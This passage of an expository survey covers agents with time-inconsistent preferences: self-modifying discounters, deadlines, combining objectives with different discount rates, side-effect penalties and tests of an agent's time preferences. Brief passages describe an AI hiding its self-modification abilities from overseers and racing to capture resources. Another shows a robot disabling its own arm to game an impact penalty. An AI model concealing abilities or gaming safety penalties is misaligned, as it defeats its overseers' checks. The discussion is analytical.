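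The hardness comes from planning precisely for a distant end, so a consistent agent with a fixed deadline can face it too. Gan and colleagues start their proof from a problem that is already just as hard, in which a consistent agent has a constant discount factor and a last step T. They note that the result also depends on writing T in binary, in which a million takes only 20 digits. If the description gets longer with every step, the hardness disappears.

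### Commitment by stored policy

Most reinforcement learning methods for unusual discount functions don't look for an equilibrium but mainly compute the policy that is best for the initial self, as Cao and Wang observe. This makes the agent a committed one. Bayraktar and colleagues complain that the designers of several such methods overlook that a later self would abandon the policy.

This is a fair criticism of an agent that makes a new plan at every step. It doesn't apply to a program that stores a policy and then carries it out, because the program never reconsiders the policy. The agent that Moghimi and colleagues built, which counts time from the start of the task, would keep its policy even if it did reconsider.

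Programs that learn an equilibrium by trial and error are much rarer. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on such programs as very limited for agents that act in continuous time.

### Rewriting the weights

An agent that can edit its own program has another way to commit itself. In the short forum post *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) proposes that a hyperbolic discounter able to modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbola to a specific point in time. The agent's discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life.

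The post offers no proof, but most of one follows from the consistency theorem. Suppose an agent with a delay-based discount function D rewrites itself on date m. Judged by its weights on that date, its later selves should carry out the plan that is best on date m. By the theorem, they will do this in every environment only if they give payoff date p the weight D(p − m), or a rescaling of it. So if the rewrite itself doesn't reduce payoffs and the agent doesn't know which environment it will face, it should become a fixed-date agent, with its weights fixed to date m.

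The same reasoning applies to other discount functions. A quasi-hyperbolic agent applies its extra impatience only to the first step after the rewrite, and discounts exponentially from then on. The rewrite works less well for the agent that always looks 24 hours ahead. If it rewrites itself at noon on Wednesday, it acquires a fixed deadline at noon on Thursday. It then gives no weight to anything later, including the reward due at 10:00 on Friday, which it would have started to value on Thursday without the rewrite. This makes the agent consistent, but unsuitable for anyone who wanted it to work all week.

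The date of the rewrite matters for hyperbolic agents as well. By day 26, the agent with k = 0.2 prefers 100 on day 30 to 110 on day 31. If day 26 is its first chance to rewrite itself, it makes that preference permanent.

abramdemski also mentions the opposite solution, in which the present self gives in and accepts the preferences of its later selves. People might come to live for the moment in this way. But it isn't something an agent would choose by its present weights, since it would lead to plans that those weights rank lower. Miller and Yampolskiy put the point more strongly. If an agent preferred its future preferences to its current ones, they argue, those would already be its current preferences.

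Miller and Yampolskiy reach the same rewrite by considering trust. An AI with inconsistent preferences can't rely on its later self to carry out its plans, so it has to treat that self partly as another agent. This complicates a well-known argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who expects AIs to protect their utility functions from change. A delay-based agent has to change its formula to protect its current preferences between dated rewards, because those preferences will shift as time passes if it leaves the formula alone.

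They also list reasons why an AI might not rewrite itself, at least at first. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or its utility function may penalize them. An AI racing to capture resources might not want to take even a few nanoseconds to make the change. An AI hiding its abilities from its overseers might wait so that it doesn't reveal it can modify itself.

Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AI that tries to control its later self by leaving it clear instructions but less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information. The successor would know that its predecessor had been better placed to decide, and might follow the instructions for fear of making a serious mistake. They concede that this fails if the predecessor can't foresee the situations its successor will meet, and that a less intelligent successor may decide badly. They offer no model or experiment to support these conjectures.

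The last reason given is that two copies of an AI can measure different amounts of elapsed time. Under relativity, a copy that travels at very high speed experiences less time than the original. Suppose that when the copy returns, the original has counted 20 days since the rewrite and the copy has counted 10. Each can have 100 now or 107 tomorrow. For the original, waiting a day leaves 21/22 of a reward's weight, so it values the 107 at 102.1 and waits. For the copy, waiting leaves 11/12, so it values the 107 at 98.1 and takes the 100. The same disagreement can arise on Earth if the AI counts only the time it has been running and somebody pauses one copy for ten days. Tying the weights to the public calendar avoids this.

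### Deadlines that agents set for themselves

An agent that can't rewrite its weights may still be able to change the rewards it will face, for example by arranging to lose one if it finishes late. Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, ask which agents would do this. In their model, an agent can complete one task for a reward that arrives a little later. The effort required varies at random, so the agent has a good reason to wait for an easier moment. The inconsistent agents use a continuous form of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and in the extreme case they multiply the value of everything after the present instant by β.

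An exponential agent never wants an earlier deadline, because it can do everything under the later deadline that it could do under the earlier one.

A naive agent never wants a deadline either, but only because it wrongly expects to do the task an instant later. Suppose the reward is 10, the discount factor β is 0.8 and the task currently takes 5 units of effort. Doing it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3. Doing it an instant later seems to be worth 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 4, because the agent then discounts the effort as well. It therefore puts the task off, and keeps doing so for the same reason. Without a deadline, it never does the task unless the effort falls to zero. If there is a deadline, it waits until the last moment and then does the task if the effort is at most 8. A deadline set by someone else would therefore help it. A deadline also helps the naive agent with a two-step rolling horizon.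 If that agent has to stop by step 10, it waits until then and earns 10/11.

A sophisticated agent sometimes sets itself a deadline. Hyndman and Bisin solved the model numerically for nearly 12,000 combinations of settings. In 43% of them the agent chose a deadline in the first twentieth of the available time, and in under 1% it chose one somewhere in the middle. In nearly all the rest it set no deadline. An immediate deadline forces the agent to do the task now or never, which stops it from procrastinating but also from waiting for an easier moment. An intermediate deadline adds little, because inconsistent agents do most of their tasks at the start or the deadline.

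When a deadline was worth setting, it raised the expected payoff by a median of about 3.5%, and by more than 10% in only about a tenth of cases. Deadlines were most common for impatient agents whose costs varied little. The 43% is a share of the settings Hyndman and Bisin chose to try, so it isn't an estimate of how often real agents would want deadlines.

In experiments, many people want deadlines, but results differ on whether deadlines help. According to Hyndman and Bisin, Ariely and Wertenbroch found in 2002 that many people set themselves binding deadlines and did better work as a result. A 2011 experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham found no improvement from deadlines. In an earlier experiment of their own, Bisin and Hyndman found strong demand for deadlines but no better performance.

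### Goals for agents that may give up

A deadline can also lead an agent to waste effort. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) models a naive quasi-hyperbolic agent that must reach a goal by a set date to earn a reward. The more the agent does in one day, the harder each further unit of work becomes.

Suppose an agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has a two-day task whose goal is 12 units of work. The effort of a day's work is the square of the amount done, and a reward of 100 arrives the day after the task ends. On day 1 the agent plans to do 4 units immediately and 8 the next day. The effort is 16 now and 64 tomorrow, which it counts as 16 + 32 = 48. The reward is worth 50 to it, so it starts. On day 2 it faces an effort of 64 for a reward still worth 50, so it gives up and gets no reward for the 4 units it has done.

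With a goal of 9 units, the agent would do 3 units on day 1 and 6 on day 2, when the reward is worth an effort of 36. This is more than twice the work it gets done with the harder goal.

Foresight would also solve the problem. A sophisticated agent with the goal of 12 knows that on day 2 it will refuse to do 8 units but would do 7, so it does 5 on day 1. By its day 1 weights, the whole task costs 25 + 24.5 = 49.5. This is less than 50, so the agent starts the task and then finishes it. A committed agent would do 4 units on day 1 and 8 on day 2, as the naive agent planned.

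In Akagi and Kurashima's model, an exponential agent never abandons a task midway, however impatient it is. A quasi-hyperbolic agent may do so if its present-bias parameter β is below a certain threshold, and a lower discount factor δ tends to raise that threshold. Earlier studies mostly set δ to 1 and so missed this effect. Splitting the task into stages, each with its own smaller reward, can help, and the best stage length gets shorter as δ falls.

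Whoever sets the goals can also exploit the agent. On longer tasks, they can get more work out of it with a goal it will never reach than with any achievable goal, and they never have to give the reward. Akagi and Kurashima find that this works best when β is low and δ is high, since the agent must care about a distant reward but keep putting off the work needed to earn it. They warn that using such goals on people could damage their confidence and trust. However, in a continuous-time model with hyperbolic discounting that Akagi and Kurashima published with a colleague in 2025, unreachable goals never produce more work than achievable ones. They have not yet established why the two models differ.

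## Objectives that combine several discount rates or use a moving baseline

An agent can have inconsistent preferences even if every objective its designer gave it is consistent. For example, a designer who wants an assistant to serve two people, or to balance quick results against long-term ones, may add the two objectives together. If the objectives have different discount factors, their sum has no constant discount factor, and the agent has to take the date into account to keep to its plans.

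### Weights that have to drift

Suppose an agent has two objectives that count the same rewards but discount them by different daily factors, 0.95 and 0.80. On day 0, the agent weights the objectives equally. It can receive 100 on day 10 or 110 on day 11. The objective with the 0.95 factor ranks the 110 higher on every date, while the other always ranks the 100 higher. On day 0, the average discounted value is 35.3 for the 100 and 36.0 for the 110, so the agent plans to wait.

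If the agent still gives the objectives equal weight on day 10, waiting one more day multiplies a reward's value by (0.95 + 0.80)/2 = 0.875. The 110 is then worth 96.3, so the agent takes the 100. It had already reversed its plan on day 5, although neither objective had changed and it had treated them equally throughout.

On day 0, a reward due on day 10 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.299 from the patient objective and 0.5 × 0.80¹⁰ = 0.054 from the impatient one. To stay consistent with its day 0 preferences, the agent must keep this ratio on day 10, weighting the patient objective (0.95/0.80)¹⁰ ≈ 5.6 times as heavily as the impatient one. The 110 is then worth 102.0 on day 10, so the agent waits.

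| Day | Consistent weight on the patient objective | Consistent weight on the impatient objective | Share of a reward's weight left after one more day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.927 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.945 |

The consistent agent gives a payoff on date p a weight of 0.5 × 0.95^p + 0.5 × 0.80^p, and this weight stays the same as time passes. Adding the two objectives together requires choosing a day 0, even though neither objective refers to a date.

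An agent that discounts only because of an unknown risk of shutdown would shift its weights in the same way, but its survival would give it evidence about that risk, whereas the agent with two objectives shifts its weights without learning anything. A designer who wanted the two objectives to count equally may not want the weight on one of them to fall to 15% after ten days.

In the forum post *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong looks for a way to repair an agent that restores its original weights every turn. The agent has a long-term reward and a short-term one, such as the pleasure of food or drugs, which it discounts more steeply. One repair is to freeze the weights on a certain date. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.80, the long-term reward will count about 5,400 times as much as the short-term one after fifty days, so freezing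 the weights then more or less abolishes the short-term reward. Another repair is to give both rewards the same discount factor. If that factor is 0.95, a steady stream of the short-term reward becomes four times as valuable as before and may now dominate the agent's long-term plans. Armstrong also suggests choosing a new objective by its results, so that the agent gets roughly the same mixture of the two rewards as before, but more efficiently.

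### The dispute over collective choice

Economists have argued over the same problem in households, companies and governments. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe a couple with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 who choose whatever gives them the most total satisfaction. Offered 10 each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 20 with 19.5 and take the 10. If both rewards come a day later, they compare 13 with 13.35 and prefer to wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of the utilities of people with the same tastes but different discount factors shows this pattern. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the combined discount function is exactly the hyperbola 1/(1 + d), where d is the delay.

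They then ask whether some other way of combining preferences would do better. The method must respect unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one stream of consumption to another, the group does too. They prove that any sufficiently smooth method that respects unanimity and is consistent by their definition must use a single member's discount factor. If no two members share a discount factor, the group must adopt that member's preferences entirely.

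A group that settles on a constant rate somewhere in the middle can reject a change that all its members favour. Suppose the agent with factors of 0.95 and 0.80 adopts 0.875 instead, and someone offers to add 763 to its rewards today, take away 1,750 tomorrow and add 1,000 the day after. This change is worth +3.0 under both original objectives but −2.6 under the compromise, so the agent turns it down. The proof constructs an offer of this kind for any compromise rate.

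Voting doesn't help either. For example, a group might have a stream of equal payments and three members, with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. Plan B changes the first three payments by +1, −6 and +6, and plan C changes them by +2, −6 and +3. The first and third members prefer B to the original stream, the first and second prefer C to B, and the second and third prefer the original stream to C. If the group decides by majority, its preferences are therefore cyclic, which makes it vulnerable to a money pump.

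Millner and Heal accept Jackson and Yariv's mathematics but not their conclusion that groups are bound to be inconsistent. Jackson and Yariv define consistency as stationarity, which requires that a single ranking of two streams stay the same when the same item is added to the start of both. By Halevy's theorem, a group whose preferences are not stationary must give up either time consistency or time invariance, so it can stay time consistent by giving up time invariance.

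They also show that a weighted sum of the utilities of people with different discount factors is time-invariant exactly when the weights never change. It is consistent exactly when, at every step, each person's weight is multiplied by that person's discount factor and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, Patience should have 62% of the weight after one day. Waiting for the 15 is then worth 10.27, against 10 for the earlier reward, so the pair keep to their plan.

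Jackson and Yariv nearly concede the point in a footnote, where they say that their definition is similar to not overturning plans as long as the group evaluates consumption the same way in each period. Millner and Heal want to drop that assumption. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), still concludes that every efficient and non-dictatorial method must be time-inconsistent. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem shows only that a group using such a method can't be stationary, which is much less worrying.

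The experimental evidence has the same gap. Jackson and Yariv had lab participants choose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. About three quarters of these planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were consistent by the paper's definition. But as Millner and Heal point out, the planners never revisited a choice later, so the results are evidence against stationarity, not consistency. Millner and Heal find some support for their view in a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. A single constant rate for the whole household clearly doesn't fit the data, but a model in which the members' weights change over time as consistency requires fits fairly well.

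Millner and Heal show that the drift is equivalent to giving everyone a constant weight but counting all the satisfaction they have had since day 0, discounted to that day. On this reading, Constantine loses influence later because he had more of what he wanted early on. This idea of fairness makes sense for a couple, or for the twins who share an inheritance, but it's harder to apply to an agent whose objectives are, say, speed and tidiness. Pakhnin (2023) surveys this literature in *Collective choice with heterogeneous time preferences* and recommends describing a decision maker by a sequence of utility functions instead of a single one. An author who does this must at least say how the preferences on one date are related to those on the next.

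### One agent, two principals

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that acts for several people, called principals. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it in any year. That year, each pays $1 million instead of earning $3 million, and in every later year each earns $6 million. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The agent tries to maximise the sum of their discounted earnings.

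| Years before expanding | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expands | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand the hotel at once, and Bob would never expand it. The best plan for the two together is to wait exactly two years before expanding. The agent therefore has to count the years, even though the hotel is the same in the third year as in the first and neither owner's preferences refer to a date.

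If the agent gives Alice and Bob equal weight afresh every year, it never expands the hotel. Each year it faces the same table, decides to expand in two years, and runs the hotel as before. The total is 13.50, and the outcome is exactly what Bob wants.

An agent that can't count can do a little better by choosing at random. If it expands with probability 1/4 each year, the expected total is 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues give 1/4 as the probability of not expanding, but their total is correct only if 1/4 is the probability of expanding.) Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best policy without a counter is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and there probably isn't one. With a counter, the problem becomes easy as long as the discount factors aren't extremely close together. After some number of steps, the agent can do no better than follow the most patient principal's best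 policy, using the other principals' preferences, in order of patience, only to break ties. It finds its policy for the earlier steps by backward induction from that point.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that no clever choice of reward function avoids this. The theorem concerns an agent that combines several objectives, each with its own reward and discount factor, and that ought to meet four conditions:

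- its preferences about the future depend only on the current state, and not on the date or on what has happened before;
- it maximises expected utility;
- if every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the agent (this is called Pareto indifference);
- it is dynamically consistent.

An agent can't meet all of these conditions if its objectives have different discount factors and it has enough options, even though each condition looks harmless on its own.

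1. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi says that an agent that meets the second and third conditions must value each option by a weighted sum of its values to the objectives. By the first condition, the weights are the same at every step.
2. Suppose the agent is about to take some action and is comparing two plans for what to do afterwards. Each objective multiplies the value of what comes afterwards by its own discount factor. With equal weights and factors of 0.95 and 0.80, the agent therefore compares the two plans using weights of 0.475 and 0.40.
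3. Once it has taken the action, it compares the same two plans using weights of 0.5 and 0.5.
4. These weights have different ratios, so if the options are varied enough, there are two plans that the agent ranks one way before the action and the other way after it. It can be consistent only if the discount factors are equal or it ignores all the objectives but one.

Consistency is hard to give up, because an agent without it can fail like the one that never expands the hotel. Pitis calls a similar failure, in an agent that divides its time between work and play, the "Procrastinator's Peril". Dropping Pareto indifference would allow a compromise rate, but such a rate can reject changes that every objective favours. Pitis instead drops the first condition, so the reward for an action depends on more than the current state (hence "non-Markovian" in the title). Millner and Heal found the same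 solution for groups of people.

The agent needs only one extra number per objective, the objective's current weight. At each step, it adds up the objectives' rewards using these weights, then multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor. If the agent stores the weights as part of the state, the problem is an ordinary decision process again, as it was when the agent stored the time.

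When the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent can work them out from a clock. But Pitis also allows a discount factor to depend on the state and the action. For example, an objective might discount by a factor of 0.80 for every step a machine is running and not at all while it is idle. Its proper weight on Friday then depends on how much the machine ran during the week, which the agent can't work out from the date.

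Pitis also considers an agent that commits to its plan for N steps at a time and then starts again with the original weights. In the hotel example, an agent that commits for three years at a time expands on schedule, but one that commits for two years never expands, because it always starts again just before it would have expanded.

### Fairness to people who arrive later

Drifting weights are a problem when an agent serves people for a long time. In the hotel, Alice's weight doubles every year relative to Bob's. If Bob sells his half in year ten to someone just as impatient, a consistent agent will give the new owner about a thousandth of Alice's weight. The defence based on lifetime satisfaction doesn't apply to the new owner, who did not benefit from the early years when Bob's preferences counted for more.

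Resetting to equal weights whenever someone new arrives would be fairer, but the agent would then abandon some of its plans. Pitis proposes a compromise called "historical discounting", in which the influence of the past fades. The agent loses some consistency but treats generations more fairly.

Any such compromise has a limit. With factors of 0.95 and 0.80, consistency requires the ratio of the two weights to grow by about 19% a day. Suppose the agent lets the ratio grow by this amount each day, then takes its square root to pull it back towards equality. Starting from 1, the ratio rises to about 1.19 and stays there. At first the agent is closer to consistency than one that restores equal weights every day, but once the ratio has settled, it departs from the previous day's plan by the same 19% a day. Any scheme that stops the ratio from growing forever must eventually cancel all of the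 growth, and the choice of scheme affects only when this happens.

### Penalties with a moving baseline

Like combining different discount rates, using a moving baseline can make an objective depend on clock time even when none of its parts mention time. AI designers sometimes subtract a penalty for side effects so that an agent doesn't do needless damage on the way to its goal. To measure side effects, the agent has to compare the world with a baseline, which may change over time.

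The simplest case is an agent that always uses the current state as its baseline. Suppose it manages a reservoir and earns 6 for every centimetre of water it sells, minus a penalty equal to the square of the drop in the water level. On Monday it does best to lower the level by 3 centimetres and stop, for a value of 18 − 9 = 9. If on Tuesday it measures the drop from that day's starting level, it will lower the water by another 3 centimetres, and so on each day. By Friday evening the level is down 15 centimetres, which is worth 90 − 225 = −135 when measured from Monday's starting level. Every day after Monday, the agent has abandoned its plan to stop, and the penalty has hardly protected the reservoir. The agent would have kept to its plan if it had kept measuring from Monday's starting level.

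A baseline can also move without depending on the evaluation date. For example, the baseline might be the previous step, with the agent losing a point for each vase it has broken since. This is an ordinary reward, which the agent can easily plan for. But some penalties depend on what the agent *could* do. For example, attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve various other goals, to discourage it from gaining too much power or destroying useful options. In a common version, the baseline is the ability the agent would have had by doing nothing on that step.

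Suppose a robot has to make ten deliveries along a corridor with a lever in it. Its ability to pull the lever is 10 × 0.9ⁿ when it is n steps away. It starts five steps away, and each delivery moves it to 4, 3, 4 and then 5 steps away. The penalties for these moves are 0.66, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.66, which total 2.77 per delivery and 27.7 for all ten.

The robot can also begin by permanently locking its own arm. This reduces its ability to pull the lever from 5.9 to 0 and incurs a single penalty of 5.9. Its ability then stays at 0 wherever it goes, so it incurs no further penalty for walking past the lever. A robot that maximises its total reward will therefore lock its arm, which is the kind of loss the penalty was meant to discourage.

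This robot gives up the option of pulling the lever only because its later penalties would have depended on that option. It was never going to pull the lever, whereas other agents that bind themselves do so because they expect to misbehave later.

It isn't obvious that this should count as inconsistency. An agent with consistent preferences normally has no reason to accept a loss to restrict its later choices, and the robot does accept one. But it also makes a plan on the first step and carries it out to the end. If the state records whether the arm is locked, the penalty is a fixed function of what happens, and the robot is dynamically consistent in the usual sense. The usual argument against accepting such a loss assumes that an unused option carries no penalty, but here it does.

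Using a fixed baseline wouldn't entirely solve the problem. If the penalty compared the robot's ability with its starting value of 5.9, a permanent lock would incur a penalty of 5.9 on every step, so the robot wouldn't lock its arm permanently. But it would still have an incentive to use a lock that opens slowly, so that pulling the lever always takes at least five steps. Its ability would then stay at 5.9 wherever it went, and it would never incur a penalty.

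A designer could instead calculate the robot's ability as though its arm always worked. The robot might then push a crate in front of the lever, which has much the same effect as disabling the arm. The designer would have to decide whether the calculation should ignore the crate too, and there is no clear line between restricting the robot and changing the world around it.

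## How to test and model an agent whose time preferences are unknown

Someone testing a real agent has to infer how it treats time from its answers or behaviour, because they don't start with a list of its weights. The result depends on when they test it.

### Why one sitting is not enough

Suppose a tester questions two agents at noon on Monday. One has a fixed deadline at 17:00 on Friday. The other has a rolling horizon of 101 hours, which at that moment also ends at 17:00 on Friday. The agents will give the same answer to every question about dated rewards. By noon on Friday, the rolling horizon reaches 17:00 on Tuesday, and the agents disagree about a reward due on Saturday.

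The same problem arises whatever weights an agent reveals on Monday. We can't tell from its answers whether, by Friday, it will have kept those weights on the same calendar dates, shifted them forward with the present, or adopted new ones.

Asking the agent on Monday what it will choose on Friday doesn't help much, because a naive agent will wrongly predict that it will keep to its plan.

### Halevy's experiment

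To observe changes of mind directly, Halevy questioned first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia twice. They had to attend a tutorial every week anyway, so collecting a later payment cost them little extra trouble. Each student filled in lists of twelve choices between $100 on one date and another amount a week later. The later amount rose from $99 on the first line to $110 on the last, so the line where a student switched gives the lowest amount for which they would wait a week. Halevy collected three of these prices from each student:

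- the initial price, for waiting a week instead of taking $100 immediately;
- the planned price, given on the same day, for waiting until week 5 instead of taking $100 in week 4;
- the actual price, given in week 4, for the same choice between week 4 and week 5.

A student's answers are stationary if the initial and planned prices are equal, consistent if the planned and actual prices are equal, and time-invariant if the initial and actual prices are equal. For example, if a student's initial and planned prices are both $103 and the actual price is $106, the answers are stationary but inconsistent. A student who passes any two of these tests must also pass the third, as Halevy's theorem requires.

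Paying the students was difficult. If an experimenter pays for both the plan and the later choice, students can spread their money over the two weeks by choosing differently each time. If the experimenter doesn't mention the later choice in advance, they may start to expect other surprises. In the main experiment, Halevy told the students at the start that they would choose again and that a coin toss would decide which choice counted. But a student who dislikes risk can then make the outcome certain by giving the same answer twice.

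Halevy therefore ran a second version with a gap of five weeks. The students knew there would be a second part but not what it would involve, and only their later choices counted. In both versions, Halevy paid a few students in each tutorial based on the $100 lists and the others based on similar lists that started from $10.

Halevy analysed 117 of the 149 students who began the main experiment. The others missed the second part, switched back and forth within a list, or always took the later payment. He analysed 59 of 72 in the second version.

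| Properties the answers satisfy | Equal prices | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | all | 41 | 22 |
| Stationarity only | initial and planned | 25 | 12 |
| Consistency only | planned and actual | 15 | 3 |
| Time invariance only | initial and actual | 12 | 6 |
| None | none | 24 | 16 |
| Total | | 117 | 59 |

In the main experiment, 48% of the students were consistent, 56% were stationary and 45% were time-invariant. The shares in the second version were 42%, 58% and 47%, so the wish to avoid risk probably explains little of the consistency in the main experiment. Halevy writes in the summary that at least half of the students were consistent, but this is true only if two prices that differ by $1 count as equal. Treating them as equal is reasonable because a student may be indifferent at the line where they switch, and it raises the consistent share to 60%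 in the main experiment and 56% in the second version.

If people discount hyperbolically from the present, those who change their minds should all become less patient than they had planned to be. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient. Some of the changes probably had more to do with a shortage of cash than with time preferences. Twenty-five students took every immediate payment on at least one of the $100 lists, as someone short of money might, and only 4 of those 25 were time-invariant.

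### Three questions for an agent with a deadline

Halevy tested only people, but his logic also applies to an artificial agent. To find out whether an agent has a fixed deadline at 17:00 on Friday, a tester could run one copy with its clock set to noon on Monday and another with its clock set to noon on Friday. Each choice is between a reward of 100 and another reward that arrives 24 hours later. The later reward ranges from 99 to 130 in steps of 1, with a final offer of 10,000.

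1. At noon on Monday: 100 immediately, or more at noon on Tuesday? This gives the initial price.
2. At noon on Monday: 100 at noon on Friday, or more at noon on Saturday? This gives the planned price.
3. At noon on Friday: 100 immediately, or more at noon on Saturday? This gives the actual price.

The final offer is very large so that it separates a steep discounter, who will accept it, from an agent that gives no weight to Saturday and will refuse. The table shows some possible results, where "none" means the agent turned down even the 10,000.

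| Initial price | Planned price | Actual price | Properties the answers satisfy | Diagnosis they support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | none | none | consistency only | fixed deadline between noon on Friday and noon on Saturday |
| 101 | none | 101 | time invariance only | rolling horizon of between 96 and 120 hours |
| 101 | 101 | none | stationarity only | a deadline that did not affect Monday's answers |
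| 101 | 101 | 101 | all three | no deadline and no discounting |
| 106 | 106 | 106 | all three | constant discount factor of about 0.95 a day, no deadline |
| 121 | 112 | 121 | time invariance only | hyperbola with k = 0.2, counted from the present |
| 121 | 112 | 112 | consistency only | hyperbola with k = 0.2, counted from Monday |

The first two rows are identical on Monday. On Friday, the agent with the deadline keeps to its plan, while the agent with the rolling horizon abandons its own.

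The first row doesn't prove that the agent is consistent in general. An agent could have a Friday deadline and also discount hyperbolically from the present. It would refuse to wait for Saturday whichever date the tester asked, so the deadline would hide the inconsistency. To catch this, the tester should add a pair of rewards that both arrive before the deadline, such as 100 at noon on Thursday or more at noon on Friday. With k = 0.2, the smallest whole-number Friday reward the agent would wait for is 113 if the tester asks on Monday and 121 if the tester asks on Thursday. For an agent with only the deadline, it is 101 both times.

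An agent that gives no value to weekend rewards would also produce the first row. The tester can rule this out by moving the deadline to the following Friday and asking again. If the deadline explained the first row, the planned and actual prices should both fall to 101.

An agent that answers partly at random needs to be asked each question several times on the same simulated date, to measure how much its answers vary by chance. A difference between dates is evidence of inconsistency only if it is larger than this variation.

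### Other reasons for a changed answer

An agent may change its answer because it has learned something. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that this can seriously mislead an experimenter. It discusses a study by Read and van Leeuwen, which most people take as evidence of inconsistency, in which about half of the subjects chose a healthy snack a week in advance but only about 20% did so on the day.

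Yet a population of consistent people could produce the same figures. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of finding the unhealthy snack better by 1 on the day, and a 20% chance of feeling so full that it is worse by 5. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because on average the unhealthy one is worse by 0.2. If 38% of people don't know and the rest do, then 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way. (Strack and Taubinsky give the share who switch as 38%, but a fifth of those who didn't know still want the healthy snack.)

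Strack and Taubinsky prove that, when an agent ranks two options and may learn something before choosing between them, its choices rule out consistency only if it always reverses its earlier ranking. Estimates of an agent's degree of inconsistency are equally unreliable. In another of their examples, someone plans to do half of a task on the first of two days, but on average does only 45% when the day comes. Depending on what an analyst assumes about how this person learns the costs of working, the estimate of β ranges from 0.15, an extreme bias towards the present, to 8.17, an extreme bias towards the future.

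However, they note that asking twice is a good test when nothing random happens between the two dates. A tester can arrange this much more easily for software than for people, by giving both copies the same files and messages and changing only the clock. The agent can still learn something from the date. For example, an agent that is running on Friday may infer that nobody is likely to shut it down soon, so the tester should state any such risks on both dates.

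The agent's trust in the payer can change too. *Supplement to “Time Consistency”* (Halevy, 2015) describes a smaller experiment from 2009 in which one group of students began a week after the other. Four of the 28 students in the first group were consistent without being stationary, compared with none of the 30 in the second. Halevy suspected that the first group had initially doubted he would pay. The numbers are small, but the explanation is plausible, and an AI agent has even more reason to doubt that it will receive a promised reward. The tester can state the chance of payment and ask the agent on each date how likely it thinks payment is.

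Memory can make an inconsistent agent look consistent. Halevy didn't let students see their first answers, but some may have remembered and repeated them. He counts such students as consistent, since remembering a plan may be how a person sticks to it. A tester can run one copy of an agent with a record of its earlier answers and one without. If only the copy with the record keeps to the plan, the agent's consistency depends on that record and may disappear if somebody deletes it.

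Finally, the agent may misread the date. Suppose the agent with the 101-hour horizon still thinks on Friday that it is Monday. It will again refuse to wait for Saturday, and so look like an agent with a fixed deadline. Conversely, if the Friday agent's instructions say "by Friday", on Friday it may take this to mean the following Friday, accept 101 on Saturday and look inconsistent. The tester should write out dates in full and ask each copy how many hours remain until each reward and until the deadline.

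### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Often a modeller can't question the agent and has only a record of what it did. This is much weaker evidence, because it leaves out what the agent had planned and what it would have done in other situations. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) describes using such records to test for inconsistency as very challenging.

Behaviour before a deadline is especially hard to interpret. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study a quasi-hyperbolic agent that can do a task once before a deadline, for a payoff that varies at random from day to day. The agent becomes more likely to do the task as the deadline approaches. They prove that any record with this pattern fits any values of β and δ if the modeller doesn't know how the payoffs vary.

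For example, suppose a task can be done on day 1 or day 2, and on each day doing it is worth 5 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 1/4. On day 2, the agent does the task if it is worth 5 or 1. On day 1, waiting is therefore worth 2.75 to an agent with β = 1 and 1.375 to an agent with β = 1/2, so both do the task if it is worth 5 and wait if it is worth 1 or −1. Each agent does the task on day 1 half of the time and, if it is still undone, on day 2 three quarters of the time. Their records therefore look the same, even though only the first agent is consistent.

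Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They need a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's rewards lead to its actions. Most assume exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, extends the theory to any discount function that depends on delay.

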